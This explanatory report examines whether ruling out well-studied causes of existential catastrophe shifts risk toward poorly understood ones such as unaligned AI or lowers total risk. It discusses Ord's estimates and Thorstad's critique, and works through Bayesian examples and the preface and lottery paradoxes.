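# If known causes of existential catastrophe are ruled out, does the risk move to the causes we cannot assess, or does it fall?

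## What is the disagreement about?

An existential risk is the chance of an event that would end humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. To estimate that chance for this century, researchers often list possible causes, such as asteroid impact, nuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence, and assess each one. Some causes leave records or follow physics that scientists can model, and several of these now look much less likely to end humanity than they did at first. From this, some people conclude that the danger must lie with the causes nobody can study well. Others conclude that the danger is smaller than it seemed, and that the poorly understood causes deserve less credence too.

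### Terms

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the founding definition of an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is the simplest case, but a permanent collapse or an endless worldwide tyranny would also count. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the critical book *Calamity Theory*, quotes the definition and faults it for excluding planetary disasters that humanity survives, however much suffering they bring. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveyed the rival definitions and found the notion not completely clear. One open question is whether a catastrophe consists in a loss of expected value or of potential. The vagueness matters here because a cause shown to be incapable of killing everyone might still wreck the future in some other lasting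 way.

Total risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe from any cause within a stated period, here the present century. A per-cause estimate, or level, is the probability of such a catastrophe from one named cause in the same period. A cause's share is the fraction of total risk that it makes up. A cause with a low level may still make up nearly all of the total risk if the total is very small.

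A scrutable cause is one that researchers can assess with records, measurements or tested models. Asteroid impact is an example, because astronomers can date craters and track orbits. For an inscrutable cause, such evidence is scarce, and estimates rest mostly on argument and judgement. Examples include AI systems far more capable than people, and causes that nobody has yet foreseen. The distinction is a matter of degree, and an inscrutable cause can become scrutable as evidence comes in. To rule a cause out is to judge, after study, that its chance of bringing about a catastrophe this century is not substantial, even if it is not zero.

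Conditioning means working out how probable something is, supposing that something else is true. Imagine a garage that sees 100 cars of the same model. Ninety are sound, eight have a fault in parts that the mechanic can inspect, and two have a fault in sealed electronics that he cannot inspect. A car picked at random has a 2 in 100 chance of an electronic fault. Now suppose that a warning light comes on in every faulty car and in no sound one. If a driver sees the light, her car must be one of the ten faulty ones, so the chance of an electronic fault is 2 in 10. The chance is higher because she is now comparing her car with a smaller group, not because anything has happened to the electronics.

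### Ord's table

The standard example of a total risk divided among causes comes from *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He gave his best guess of the chance that each cause would lead to an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

| Cause | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human values) | 1 in 10 | 10 |
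| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Unforeseen human-made causes | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Other human-made causes (lasting dystopia, nanotechnology and so on) | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 | 16.7 |

The book also gives estimates for natural causes such as asteroids, all of them very small. The rows above add up to about 19 per cent, a little more than the stated total, but the difference matters little with such round figures. Ord warned readers not to take the figures as precise. He meant them to show the right order of magnitude and thought each could easily be three times too high or too low.

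The top four rows of the table account for about 98 per cent of the sum, and all four concern things for which there is little record. Nuclear war and climate change, which scientists have studied for decades, account for about 1 per cent between them.

Others have published similar totals. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) cites an estimate of nearly 1 in 5 for this century from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. It also cites a 1 in 2 chance that civilisation will collapse by 2100, though a collapse is an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovers.

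Ord reviewed four of his risk estimates in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024. He said which way they had moved but gave no new numbers because, he said, the old ones were heavily rounded and none had moved very far.

Climate risk had fallen for two reasons. Emissions were heading for a path between the two lowest of the four standard scenarios, well below the worst one, on which many of the most dire predictions were based. And the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, had narrowed its likely range for the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The old range had left roughly a 1 in 6 chance of warming above 4.5°C, and much of the existential risk came from that possibility. Ord distinguished between the two changes. Lower emissions reduced the danger itself, because people had acted, whereas scientists learned from the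 narrower range that the danger had been smaller all along. In this report, ruling out a cause means making a discovery of the second kind.

Nuclear risk had risen by 2024. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the last arms-control treaty between Washington and Moscow had two years left and no successor in sight. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 per cent of the money for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had stopped funding that work. Ord had kept his nuclear figure low in the book partly because nobody knew of a scientific mechanism by which a war with the existing arsenals could cause human extinction. By 2024 he thought the arsenals were likely to grow. An assessment of a well-studied cause can therefore become outdated when the facts it relies on change.

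Ord called the picture mixed for pandemics and AI. Covid had exposed weak institutions, but several vaccines were ready within a year, when the previous record was ten years. In AI, he thought racing between companies was bad, governments' new interest was good, and the shift from game-playing agents to language models had both good and bad effects. The IPCC's revised range had moved the climate estimate in a clear direction, but about five years of major developments had given Ord no clear reason to raise or lower his estimates for pandemics and AI, the two largest named risks in his table.

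### The regression to the inscrutable

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt, is the main critic of totals like Ord's. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) described such estimates as pessimistic and argued that they tend to weaken the case for spending on existential risk. That argument is separate from his objection about evidence. He calls the lopsidedness of the table the "regression to the inscrutable", and he means this as a criticism of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has put a good deal of money into existential risk. Its members, he writes, "place increasing confidence in the least evidentially and scientifically tractable risks". He argues that they come to see each cause as less of a threat as the evidence on it comes in, and grow more confident in the risks that cannot be assessed with evidence.

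Both sides agree that the pattern exists. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, Garfinkel noticed the same correlation in Ord's ranking and did not find it surprising. Many risks look alarming at first, and a closer look usually makes people less worried, but only some risks can be examined that closely.

Thorstad stated his position most exactly in *David Thorstad*, a February 2025 episode of the podcast *Bio(un)ethical*, when the hosts, Pierson and Gibert, asked him to defend the accusation. Pierson suggested that the pattern might be reasonable. In her argument, researchers can assess asteroids and climate change rigorously and find that the existential risk is low, but they cannot do the same for AI or engineered pandemics, so whatever worry a person has should be mainly about risks where it is hard to prove the worry unwarranted. She added that this was compatible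 with a low total risk. Her point is about each cause's share of the total. If every entry in Ord's table were divided by 100, the total would drop to 1 in 600 and unaligned AI to 1 in 1,000, but AI's share would not change.

Thorstad agreed that near-term existential risk, to the extent that anyone worries about it, has to come from exotic sources that are hard to evaluate. He dismissed earthquakes, supervolcanoes, asteroids, climate change and nuclear war. He also dismissed pandemics, though he admitted that not everyone agreed about those. But he saw no evidence for putting much probability on the remaining causes, and thought that when the more plausible stories lost credibility, the probability of the others should go down "pretty heavily, too".

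Sophie Gibert, a philosopher and Pierson's co-host, then brought up the preface paradox, in which an author believes every sentence in her book but also believes that the book contains a mistake. Thorstad replied that if we assume existential risk is very high this century and then rule out all the scrutable causes, concluding that the risk must come from the inscrutable ones "would be a good inference". Without that assumption, the same findings are "very good evidence that risk is low in this century". Gibert thought the two situations differ because the author has independent evidence that there is an error somewhere in her book, while we have no comparable evidence that something terrible is coming, apart from the case for each separate threat. Thorstad agreed.

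Both halves of his answer can be true, as the garage example shows. After the mechanic checks a car and finds nothing wrong, it could be any of 92 cars, the 90 sound ones or the two with bad electronics. If the warning light is on, the fault must be in the electronics. If the car is a model without a warning light, the probability that anything is wrong has fallen from 10 in 100 to 2 in 92.

### The two arguments in full

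The argument that the risk moves to the inscrutable causes has three premises.

1. At least one cause of existential catastrophe is a real danger this century.
2. Researchers have ruled out the scrutable causes.
3. Every cause is either scrutable or inscrutable.
4. Therefore at least one inscrutable cause is a real danger this century.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and nobody in the exchange disputes this. It depends mostly on Premise 1, the high-risk assumption. That premise is slightly stronger than the claim that total risk is high, because many small causes could in principle add up to a high total. For example, 180 independent causes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a catastrophe, would create a total risk of about 1 in 6.

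The argument that the risk falls takes longer to state, because it has an intermediate conclusion.

1. Nobody has evidence that total risk is high apart from the estimates for particular causes.
2. Researchers have ruled out the scrutable causes.
3. Therefore total risk is lower than it looked before they did the research.
4. The claims about inscrutable causes resemble the claims that failed, and have less evidence behind them.
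5. When several claims of one sort fail on examination, similar claims that nobody has been able to examine deserve less confidence.
6. Therefore the estimates for inscrutable causes should fall as well.

Step 3 is almost simple arithmetic, but a lower risk can still be high. Setting nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage to zero in Ord's table reduces the sum only from about 19.0 to 18.7 per cent, because Ord had already given those causes low probabilities. The findings can only be the strong evidence of low risk that Thorstad takes them for if the scrutable causes made up much of the total to begin with, or if ruling them out is also a reason to lower the other estimates.

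Step 6 does not follow without premises 4 and 5, which are meant to show that ruling out known causes lowers the risk from the others. In the garage, a clean inspection raises the chance of an electronic fault from 2 in 100 to 2 in 92, because brakes and electronics fail separately. For the remaining risk to fall, Thorstad needs something that connects the causes. He suggests that the same kind of alarm has proved false before, and that human beings are hard to kill by any means because they are numerous, widely scattered and able to make vaccines.

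Both sides accept that if there is a real danger and it does not come from scrutable causes, it must come from inscrutable ones. They disagree about whether anyone has good reason to believe that condition holds, and about what we can learn about the remaining causes by ruling out the others. Pierson's suggestion does not assume that the risk is high, so only the second disagreement affects it. Ord gave a best guess for each area instead of fixing a total and looking for causes to account for it, so a defender of his table could drop the argument that the risk moves and still hold that 1 in 10 is the right figure for AI.

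That defence would have to answer Thorstad's view of where estimates should start. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, he says that claims of significant near-term existential risk from AI and biological threats were not very plausible to begin with and have not since gained enough evidence, so their probabilities should stay low until someone argues for them at length. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied below the post that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible at the outset, and that Thorstad could not treat his own starting point as the default that everyone else must argue against.

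## What happens to the other estimates when one cause is ruled out?

Thorstad and Chappell disagree about what the initial estimate should be. Updating it as researchers rule out causes one by one is mostly arithmetic, and an invented example with round numbers can show nearly all of it.

Suppose there are ten possible causes of an existential catastrophe, each with a 10 per cent probability of being a real danger this century. The ten are independent, so nobody can learn anything about one by studying another. Each has a 90 per cent probability of being harmless, so the probability that all ten are harmless is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. The probability that at least one is a real danger is therefore about 65 per cent.

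Suppose researchers now study nine of the causes and establish with certainty that all nine are harmless, but nobody can study the tenth. Because the causes are independent, the tenth still has a 10 per cent probability of being dangerous. It is the only candidate left, so the probability that there is any real danger falls from 65 per cent to 10 per cent.

Someone who makes the high-risk assumption, that at least one of the ten causes is dangerous, gets a different answer from the same findings. She starts by discarding the 35 per cent of cases in which all ten are harmless. The tenth cause is dangerous in 10 of the remaining 65 percentage points, so she puts its probability of being dangerous at about 15 per cent. As the researchers rule out the other nine, her estimate rises to 100 per cent.

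| Causes ruled out | At least one is a real danger (no assumption) | Tenth cause (no assumption) | Tenth cause (high-risk assumption) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 10% | 15% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% | 24% |
| 8 | 19% | 10% | 53% |
| 9 | 10% | 10% | 100% |

The last two columns differ only in whether they allow for the possibility that nothing on the list is dangerous. Without the assumption, each clean result makes that possibility more probable, until it reaches 90 per cent. The assumption sets its probability to zero from the start, and no number of clean results can raise it.

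Most of the increase in the last column comes at the end. Halfway through the list, the estimate for the tenth cause has risen only from 15 to 24 per cent. In Pierson and Gibert's recorded conversation with Thorstad, Gibert described an author who checks the first 50 of 5,000 sentences in her book, finds them all true, and becomes more suspicious of the rest. Gibert thought this paradoxical. Suppose each sentence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, independently of the others, and the author knows there is a mistake somewhere. Her 50 checks then raise the probability that any given remaining sentence is false by less than a thousandth of its value. She would have good reason to suspect a particular sentence only after checking almost all the others. The argument that risk moves to the inscrutable causes therefore works only if nearly all the known causes have been ruled out and the high-risk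 assumption holds.

### Level and share

The figures so far are probabilities that a cause is a real danger, but a real danger may never cause a catastrophe. Suppose that a real danger has a 1 in 5 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and that a harmless cause has no chance. Each of the ten causes then has a 2 per cent risk of causing one. The total risk is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent, which happens to be close to Ord's 1 in 6.

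When researchers rule out nine of the ten causes, total risk falls from 18 per cent to 2 per cent. The tenth cause's share of the total rises from 10 per cent to 100 per cent, but the risk from it stays at 2 per cent. Someone who reported only shares would seem to have become far more worried about the tenth cause, when she had only stopped worrying about the other nine.

Under the high-risk assumption that at least one of the ten causes is a real danger, ruling out nine does raise the estimate for the tenth, from about 3 per cent to 20 per cent. Total risk falls even under this assumption, from 28 per cent to 20 per cent, because there could have been two or three real dangers at the start, and ruling out nine causes leaves exactly one.

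A cause's share of the total risk is the right quantity for some purposes. *Total existential risk*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, explains that a figure for the total lets people compare particular risks by how much each contributes. The comparison assumes that all existential catastrophes are about equally bad, so that the causes differ only in probability. Someone dividing a fixed sum among causes can rely mostly on shares. Someone deciding whether to spend the money on existential risk or on malaria needs the probabilities themselves, because a cause that makes up all of a 2 per cent risk has the same share as one that makes up all of a 20 per cent risk.

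The distinction also affects how to read Ord's table, which he drew up after decades of research on nuclear war and climate change. Suppose someone, before most of that research, put each of those two causes at 5 per cent and otherwise agreed with Ord. Her total would have been about 25 per cent, and unaligned AI would have made up about 35 per cent of the sum of her estimates. If the research then persuaded her to cut both figures to Ord's 0.1 per cent, her total would fall to about 17 per cent and AI's share would rise to about 53 per cent, although her estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe would still be 10 per cent.

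In the invented history, the pattern that Thorstad calls the regression to the inscrutable appears even though no one raises an estimate for an inscrutable cause. So a lopsided table doesn't prove that people have become more confident of the danger from AI. To show that, a critic would need people's earlier estimates for AI and would have to find that those estimates rose as the other causes were ruled out. Thorstad also argues that the estimate for AI should have fallen, but that depends on whether some shared factor links the causes.

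### The letter in the desk

It is natural to think that probability taken away from nine causes has to go somewhere, and in some problems it does. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked students to imagine searching a desk for an important letter. There is an 80 per cent chance that the letter is in the desk and a 20 per cent chance that it is somewhere else. If it is in the desk, it is equally likely to be in any of the eight drawers, so each drawer starts at 10 per cent. The searcher opens seven drawers and finds nothing.

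The eighth drawer now has a probability of one third, and so does the desk as a whole, which started at 80 per cent. One student in Jerusalem made this easy to see by treating the other 20 per cent as two extra hiding places outside the desk, each as likely as a drawer. That makes ten equally likely places. The search has eliminated seven, and the eighth drawer is one of the three that remain.

Suppose there are n drawers, the searcher starts with probability L that the letter is in the desk, and i drawers have turned out to be empty. The probability that the letter is in the next drawer is then L / (n − iL). With eight drawers and L = 0.8, the probability for the last drawer after seven empty ones is 0.8 / (8 − 5.6), or one third. Multiplying the next drawer's probability by the number of unopened drawers gives the probability that the letter is in the desk. As more drawers turn out to be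 empty, the probability for the next drawer rises and the probability for the desk falls, unless the searcher was certain at the start that the letter was or was not there.

People find this combination hard. Of the 61 students in the main experiment, only 12 got both directions right, and none gave the correct set of numbers for any version of the problem. Two thirds of the answers came from holding some quantity fixed. Some students left the probability for the desk unchanged, as in "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others kept the probability for a single drawer at 10 per cent and took 10 points off the desk for each empty drawer. When Falk and colleagues redrew the problem as a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, so that students could see everywhere the letter might be, a third of the answers in the first full survey were correct. Yet none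 of the students who succeeded could then solve the same problem about waiting for a late bus.

Keeping the estimate for the drawer at 10 per cent is a mistake when looking for a letter, but keeping the corresponding estimate unchanged is correct for the ten independent causes. The letter must be in exactly one place, so when one drawer turns out to be empty, every other hiding place becomes a little more probable, including the ones outside the desk. Dangers do not exclude each other in this way. AI and engineered pathogens could both be dangerous, or neither could be. If scientists discovered that no pathogen could ever end humanity, the risk from other causes would not have to rise to make up the difference.

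Humanity can go extinct only once, so extinction by AI and extinction by a pandemic are mutually exclusive outcomes. But a third outcome is that neither happens, and nearly everyone who makes such estimates considers it by far the most probable. When researchers rule out a cause, most of its probability moves to that third outcome. If we treat Ord's causes as mutually exclusive and rule out nuclear war and climate change, the probability for AI rises from 10 per cent to 10.02 per cent.

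The probability for the eighth drawer rose as far as it did because the searcher began 80 per cent sure that the item was in the desk. A searcher who began 99 per cent sure would have ended at 93 per cent for that drawer. Suppose instead that the drawers are eight equally likely ways for humanity to end, with a total probability of 1 in 6. Ruling out seven raises the probability of the last from 2.1 per cent to 2.4 per cent, while the total falls from 16.7 per cent to the same 2.4 per cent.

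In the Sherlock Holmes story "The Six Napoleons", which Falk and colleagues discuss, Holmes deduces that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. As each bust is smashed and found empty, he grows more confident about the next, until he is certain about the last. Falk and colleagues quote Jones, who remarked in 1966 that a scientist would have started with perhaps a 50 per cent chance that Holmes's theory was right. On that figure, after five empty busts the sixth would have had a 1 in 7 chance of containing the pearl. The rest of Holmes's confidence came from his initial deduction that the pearl was in one of the busts.

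### What exactly are we assuming?

People who say "assume that existential risk is high" may mean any of several things, and each affects the estimate for the last cause differently.

In the ten-cause example, with a 2 per cent level for each cause, the tenth cause initially has about an 11 per cent probability of being responsible if a catastrophe happens this century. That probability rises to 100 per cent once researchers have ruled out the other nine. Both figures assume that a catastrophe happens, so they don't measure how likely one is. Similarly, a healthy man of twenty-five can accept that an accident would be one of the likelier explanations if he died next year, without expecting to have one. Thorstad accepted Pierson's suggestion in this sense, and still thought there would probably be no catastrophe.

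Supposing that at least one cause is a real danger is different, because it describes the situation now, before any catastrophe. A cause can be a real danger this century without bringing one about. This supposition raises each remaining cause's probability of bringing about a catastrophe, as well as its share of the total risk. After nine exclusions, it gives the tenth cause a 20 per cent chance instead of 2 per cent. The argument that the risk moves depends on this high-risk assumption. If it is true, the remaining cause deserves ten times as much concern. Anyone can suppose it to see what would follow, but acting on the result requires a reason to believe it.

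People can also reason from a total that they worked out themselves, and this is easy to do without noticing. Suppose a researcher estimates the probability that each of ten causes is a real danger, and combines the estimates to get a 65 per cent probability that at least one of them is. A year later, nine of the causes have turned out to be harmless. Like the students who kept the desk at 80 per cent, she keeps her total at 65 per cent, and concludes that the tenth cause has a 65 per cent probability of being a real danger.

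Her total was based only on ten estimates, so when nine of them change she has to recalculate it, which gives 10 per cent. Pierson made the same point later in the conversation with Thorstad, saying that the existential risk people assign should decrease as they rule out the obvious risks, because fewer things could contribute to it.

The researcher might reply that her 65 per cent was not based only on the ten estimates. Perhaps she also had some general reason to think the century dangerous, such as a pattern in history. If so, she should condition on that reason and ask how strong it is, because her old figure mixes it with nine estimates she has since abandoned.

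### Ord's total without some of its causes

Ord's total can be recalculated in the same way, using more realistic numbers than ten equal causes. If the causes are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the chances of surviving each one. The philosopher Adam Elga, who studied decisions about existential risks with Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths, gives the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of surviving, which leaves a 1.6 per cent chance of surviving both.

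Dividing the overall chance of survival by the chance of surviving one cause gives the chance of surviving the rest. Ord puts the total risk this century at 1 in 6, which leaves an 83.3 per cent chance of survival. He puts the chance of surviving nuclear war at 99.9 per cent, and climate change the same. Dividing 0.833 by 0.999 twice gives 0.835, so the total risk without those two causes is 16.5 per cent. He puts the chance of surviving unaligned AI at 90 per cent. Dividing 0.833 by 0.9 gives 0.926, so the total risk without AI alone is 7.4 per cent.

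| Cause ruled out | Total risk afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Nuclear war and climate change | 16.5% |
| Unaligned AI | 7.4% |
| Everything except unaligned AI | 10% |

Calculating from Ord's estimates for each cause gives slightly different figures. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of published estimates of existential risk, lists most of them. Multiplying the chances of surviving each of Ord's causes implies a total risk of about 17.8 per cent, whereas Ord states 1 in 6. His rounding could explain the gap. Removing AI lowers the total from 17.8 to 8.7 per cent, while removing nuclear war and climate change instead lowers it to 17.7 per cent. Simply adding the estimates gives a total above 17.8 per cent, because it counts twice the cases in which two causes would each have been fatal.

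Overlap of this kind makes a big difference only when the risks are large. In Elga's example, the catastrophe that humanity has a 40 per cent chance of surviving is a 60 per cent risk, but proving it harmless would lower the total only from 98.4 to 96 per cent, because the other catastrophe would probably end humanity anyway. A reader of Elga's post objected that real extinction risks are far lower, and that simply adding and subtracting risks of 10 per cent or less introduces little error. Elga agreed that the difference is modest for such risks. In Ord's table, removing AI lowers the total by 9.3 percentage points, whereas simple subtraction would lower it by 10.

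Anyone who accepts Ord's figures would learn little from a proof that nuclear war and climate change were not existential dangers. The earlier research was still informative, since it lowered the total by about 8 percentage points for the imaginary person who began at 5 per cent for each cause. Anyone who treats the research as evidence of low risk can count that drop, but subtracting it from a table that already allows for it would count it twice.

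Uncertainty about Ord's figures changes the comparison less than one might expect. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird found Ord's margin of error, a factor of three, surprisingly narrow for such a subject, and suggested that uncertainty of whole orders of magnitude might be appropriate. Suppose nuclear war and climate change are each ten times as dangerous as Ord thought, and his other estimates are unchanged. The total is then 18.2 per cent, and ruling out both lowers it to 16.5 per cent. If instead the AI estimate is ten times too high, the total is 8.3 per cent, and ruling out AI lowers it by less than one percentage point. How much a person learns from ruling out a cause depends on how much of the total risk they had assigned to it.

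If we kept Ord's total estimate of 1 in 6 after learning that AI was harmless, the combined risk from the other causes would have to rise from 7.4 per cent to 16.7 per cent. The estimated danger from pathogens, nuclear weapons and everything else would more than double, though nobody had learned anything about them. Few people would accept this, but keeping the total fixed is no more reasonable when asteroids and nuclear war are ruled out and the estimate for AI rises.

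A cause can also add to existential risk by making other causes worse. In a 2020 interview quoted in Aird's database, Ord guessed that existential risk would fall by between about 0.1 and 1 per cent if climate change were somehow not an issue over the coming century. Aird takes this to mean percentage points of total risk, which could be several times the direct effect. Ord's reasons were that the people now fighting climate change could work on other problems, and that international tensions would ease. But he was imagining a world without climate change. The distinction he later drew between lowering a risk and discovering that it had always been lower applies here. Discovering that warming cannot by itself end humanity would not reduce the warming or any tensions between states that it causes. Ruling out a cause as a direct threat therefore removes only its direct risk from the total.

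### Evidence that falls short of certainty

So far the example has assumed either that we have no reason to think at least one cause is a real danger or that we are certain of it. Real evidence would fall somewhere between the two. We can see its effect by imagining 1,000 worlds in which researchers have already ruled out nine of the ten causes. The tenth cause is a real danger in 100 of these worlds and harmless in the other 900.

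A warning sign might appear in 90 per cent of the dangerous worlds and 10 per cent of the safe ones. Because there are nine times as many safe worlds, the sign appears in 90 of each, and someone who sees it should put the tenth cause at 50 per cent. A much more reliable sign might appear in every dangerous world and only 1 in 100 of the safe ones. It would then appear in 100 dangerous worlds and 9 safe ones, so the probability would be about 92 per cent.

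The effect of the evidence depends on the Bayes factor, K, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if there is a real danger than if there is none. K is 9 for the weaker sign and 100 for the stronger one. Before the evidence, the odds that the tenth cause is a real danger are 1 to 9, or a probability of 10 per cent. The evidence multiplies the odds by K, so they become K to 9.

| Bayes factor K | Odds on the tenth cause | Probability |
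|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence either way) | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 9 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 20 | 20 to 9 | 69% |
| 100 | 100 to 9 | 92% |

The two arguments from the exchange with Thorstad correspond to the extremes of this scale. If there is no independent evidence for the total, K is 1 and the estimate for the tenth cause doesn't change. Assuming that the risk is high amounts to setting no limit on K. People who disagree about the last cause could in principle give their value of K and their reasons for it, which would be more useful than arguing about whether to assume high risk.

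The order of the evidence and the exclusions makes no difference to the result, but starting with the evidence shows how much the exclusions can lower confidence. With all ten causes still open, a sign with a K of 9 raises the probability that at least one is a real danger from 65 per cent to 94, which is enough for most people to say they are sure. Once nine causes have been ruled out, the same person should be at 50 per cent. Someone who saw the stronger sign starts at 99.5 per cent and ends at 92. The two would sound almost equally convinced at the start, and the difference in their evidence becomes clear only after the exclusions.

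The prior estimate for the last cause matters as much as K. After nine exclusions, the odds for the tenth cause are K × p / (1 − p), where p is its prior probability. If it had started at 1 per cent instead of 10, a K of 100 would raise it to 50 per cent, and a K of 9 to only about 8. Agreement about the evidence for the total would therefore not settle Thorstad's disagreement with Chappell over starting points. Two people who accept the same K and the same exclusions can still reach very different estimates for AI if one started at 10 per cent and the other at 0.1.

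This holds only for evidence that bears on whether some cause is a real danger without indicating which one. Suppose a historian takes the fears of a country's generals about the future as a sign that some cause of catastrophe must be real. If the generals were frightened because of nuclear war, their fear is evidence about nuclear war, and a finding that nuclear war could not end humanity removes whatever support their fear gave to the historian's claim. The historian cannot then treat it as evidence about AI. Likewise, a warning light wired only to the brakes gives a mechanic no reason to suspect the electronics once he has found the brakes sound.

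## When does ruling out the alternatives identify what is left?

In *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965), Makinson set out the puzzle that Gibert later put to Thorstad. He began with authors who thank their colleagues for helping and then admit that mistakes remain, as R. L. Wilder did in a 1952 textbook on the foundations of mathematics. Readers have sent such an author corrections to her earlier books, so she has good reason to expect an error in the new one. Her belief that the book contains an error seems as reasonable as her belief in each of its sentences, yet these beliefs cannot all be true.

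Makinson tentatively answered that we can judge beliefs singly or as a set, and that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set is not. He admitted the unwelcome consequence that she would have to change her beliefs to make the set rational. Nearly fifty years later, in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) accepted that a person can sometimes be rational in holding inconsistent beliefs. He added that in such cases we cannot rely on the rule that anyone who accepts several statements separately may accept them all together.

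The lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg published in 1961, raises the same difficulty. A lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner, so each ticket has a 99.9 per cent chance of losing. Someone who accepts any claim that probable will accept that each ticket will lose, while knowing that one will win. Eve (1971), in *The lottery paradox, the preface paradox and rational belief*, noted that on the traditional view of rationality the paradox counts against treating a high probability as enough reason to accept a claim.

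Another response is that belief comes in degrees. A ticket holder can be 99.9 per cent confident that each ticket will lose and still be certain that they won't all lose. These attitudes are consistent, so someone who reasons in probabilities faces no paradox. She still has to work out how confident to be about the last ticket when all the others have lost, or about the last sentence when all the others have proved correct. The lottery's rules guarantee a winner, so if 999 tickets have lost, the last one has won. But a book isn't guaranteed to contain an error, so its last sentence may be correct too.

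### Fifty sentences

Gibert gave Thorstad the example of a book of only 50 sentences, 49 of which the author has checked and found true. Suppose that, before any checking, each sentence had a 99 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 were true was then 0.99^50, or about 60.5 per cent, which left a 39.5 per cent chance of at least one error. If the author knows that the book contains an error, the last sentence must be false. If she doesn't know that, it has a 1 per cent chance of being false, the same as before she started.

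Gibert and Thorstad agreed that authors, unlike people estimating existential risk, have independent evidence of error. But the kind of evidence Makinson described would not help the author much by this stage. Suppose that all her books are 50 sentences long and that nine in ten of the earlier ones contained a mistake. She should start out about 90 per cent confident that the new one does too. But she can also use her record to estimate how often she gets a sentence wrong. For nine books in ten to contain an error, about 4.5 per cent of her sentences must be false. Once 49 sentences in the new book have passed, the last has a 4.5 per cent chance of being false. The chance that the book contains an error has also dropped to 4.5 per cent, because the error could only be in that sentence.

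She needs evidence about this particular book to have good reason to suspect the last sentence. Suppose a proofreader writes to say that he found a mistake, but forgets to say where. If he is completely reliable, the last sentence must be false. If he is careless, and sends such letters nine times as often about books with mistakes as about books without them, his letter has a Bayes factor of 9. If each sentence started with a 1 per cent chance of being false, the letter raises the odds that the last one is false from 1:99 to 9:99, or a probability of about 8 per cent.

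A historical rate of catastrophes would resemble the author's record more than the proofreader's letter, because part of the rate would be due to causes that researchers have since ruled out.

### Humanity will end some day

Thorstad compared the puzzle to his own death. He believes that any given second won't be his last, and that any fairly specific cause of death won't kill him. Yet he knows that he will die at some moment and of something. He pointed out that people in this position don't usually pick one moment or cause and declare that it must be the exception.

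He then applied the comparison to humanity. Some event will bring humanity to an end, even if only when Earth becomes uninhabitable, perhaps billions of years from now. This provides the certainty that the author of the book lacked. But Thorstad observed that this certainty is no reason to think the event is one of ten things in a table.

The certainty that humanity will end someday also doesn't place the end in this century. Gibert mentioned an argument by Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill that humanity would have more than 200,000 years left if it survived only as long as a typical mammal species. If the end were equally likely to come in any of those 2,000 centuries, the chance for this century would be 1 in 2,000. The real danger may be much higher or lower than that, but we can't learn which from the certainty of an eventual end. People who think this century is dangerous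 and people who think it is safe both expect humanity to end at some point, so that fact has a Bayes factor of 1 in their dispute.

The certainty holds only if the list covers every cause at every future date. Showing that asteroids and nuclear war won't end humanity before 2100 removes very little from such a list. By contrast, a coroner who rules out heart disease, stroke and poison can be sure that some other cause remains, because the death has already happened.

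### What an elimination needs

In *Eliminative Abduction*, the philosopher Alexander Bird set out the conditions for arguments like the coroner's. He named them Holmesian inferences, after Sherlock Holmes's advice to eliminate the impossible and believe whatever remains. They require that there is an explanation to find, that the listed hypotheses are the only ones that could provide it, and that the evidence has refuted all but one. If these conditions hold, the remaining hypothesis follows by deduction. Bird also discussed these arguments in his 2007 paper *Inference to the Only Explanation*.

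For existential risk, this means that at least one cause must be a real danger, the list of causes must be complete, and researchers must have been right to rule out the others.

Bird's main example comes from the General Hospital in Vienna, where Ignaz Semmelweis worked as a doctor in the 1840s. Childbed fever killed far more women in one of the hospital's two labour wards than in the other, and the wards' death rates between 1841 and 1846 were 9.92 and 3.88 per cent. Overcrowding could not explain the difference, because the safer ward was more crowded. Some people blamed the priest who walked through the deadlier ward on his way to dying patients, so Semmelweis had him take another route. He also had the women there give birth on their sides instead of their backs, but neither change helped.

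Then a colleague who had been wounded at a post-mortem died with the same symptoms as the women. This drew Semmelweis's attention to the medical students, who came to the deadlier ward from dissecting corpses. He made them wash their hands in chlorinated water. From 1847 to 1858, the death rates in the two wards were 3.57 and 3.05 per cent.

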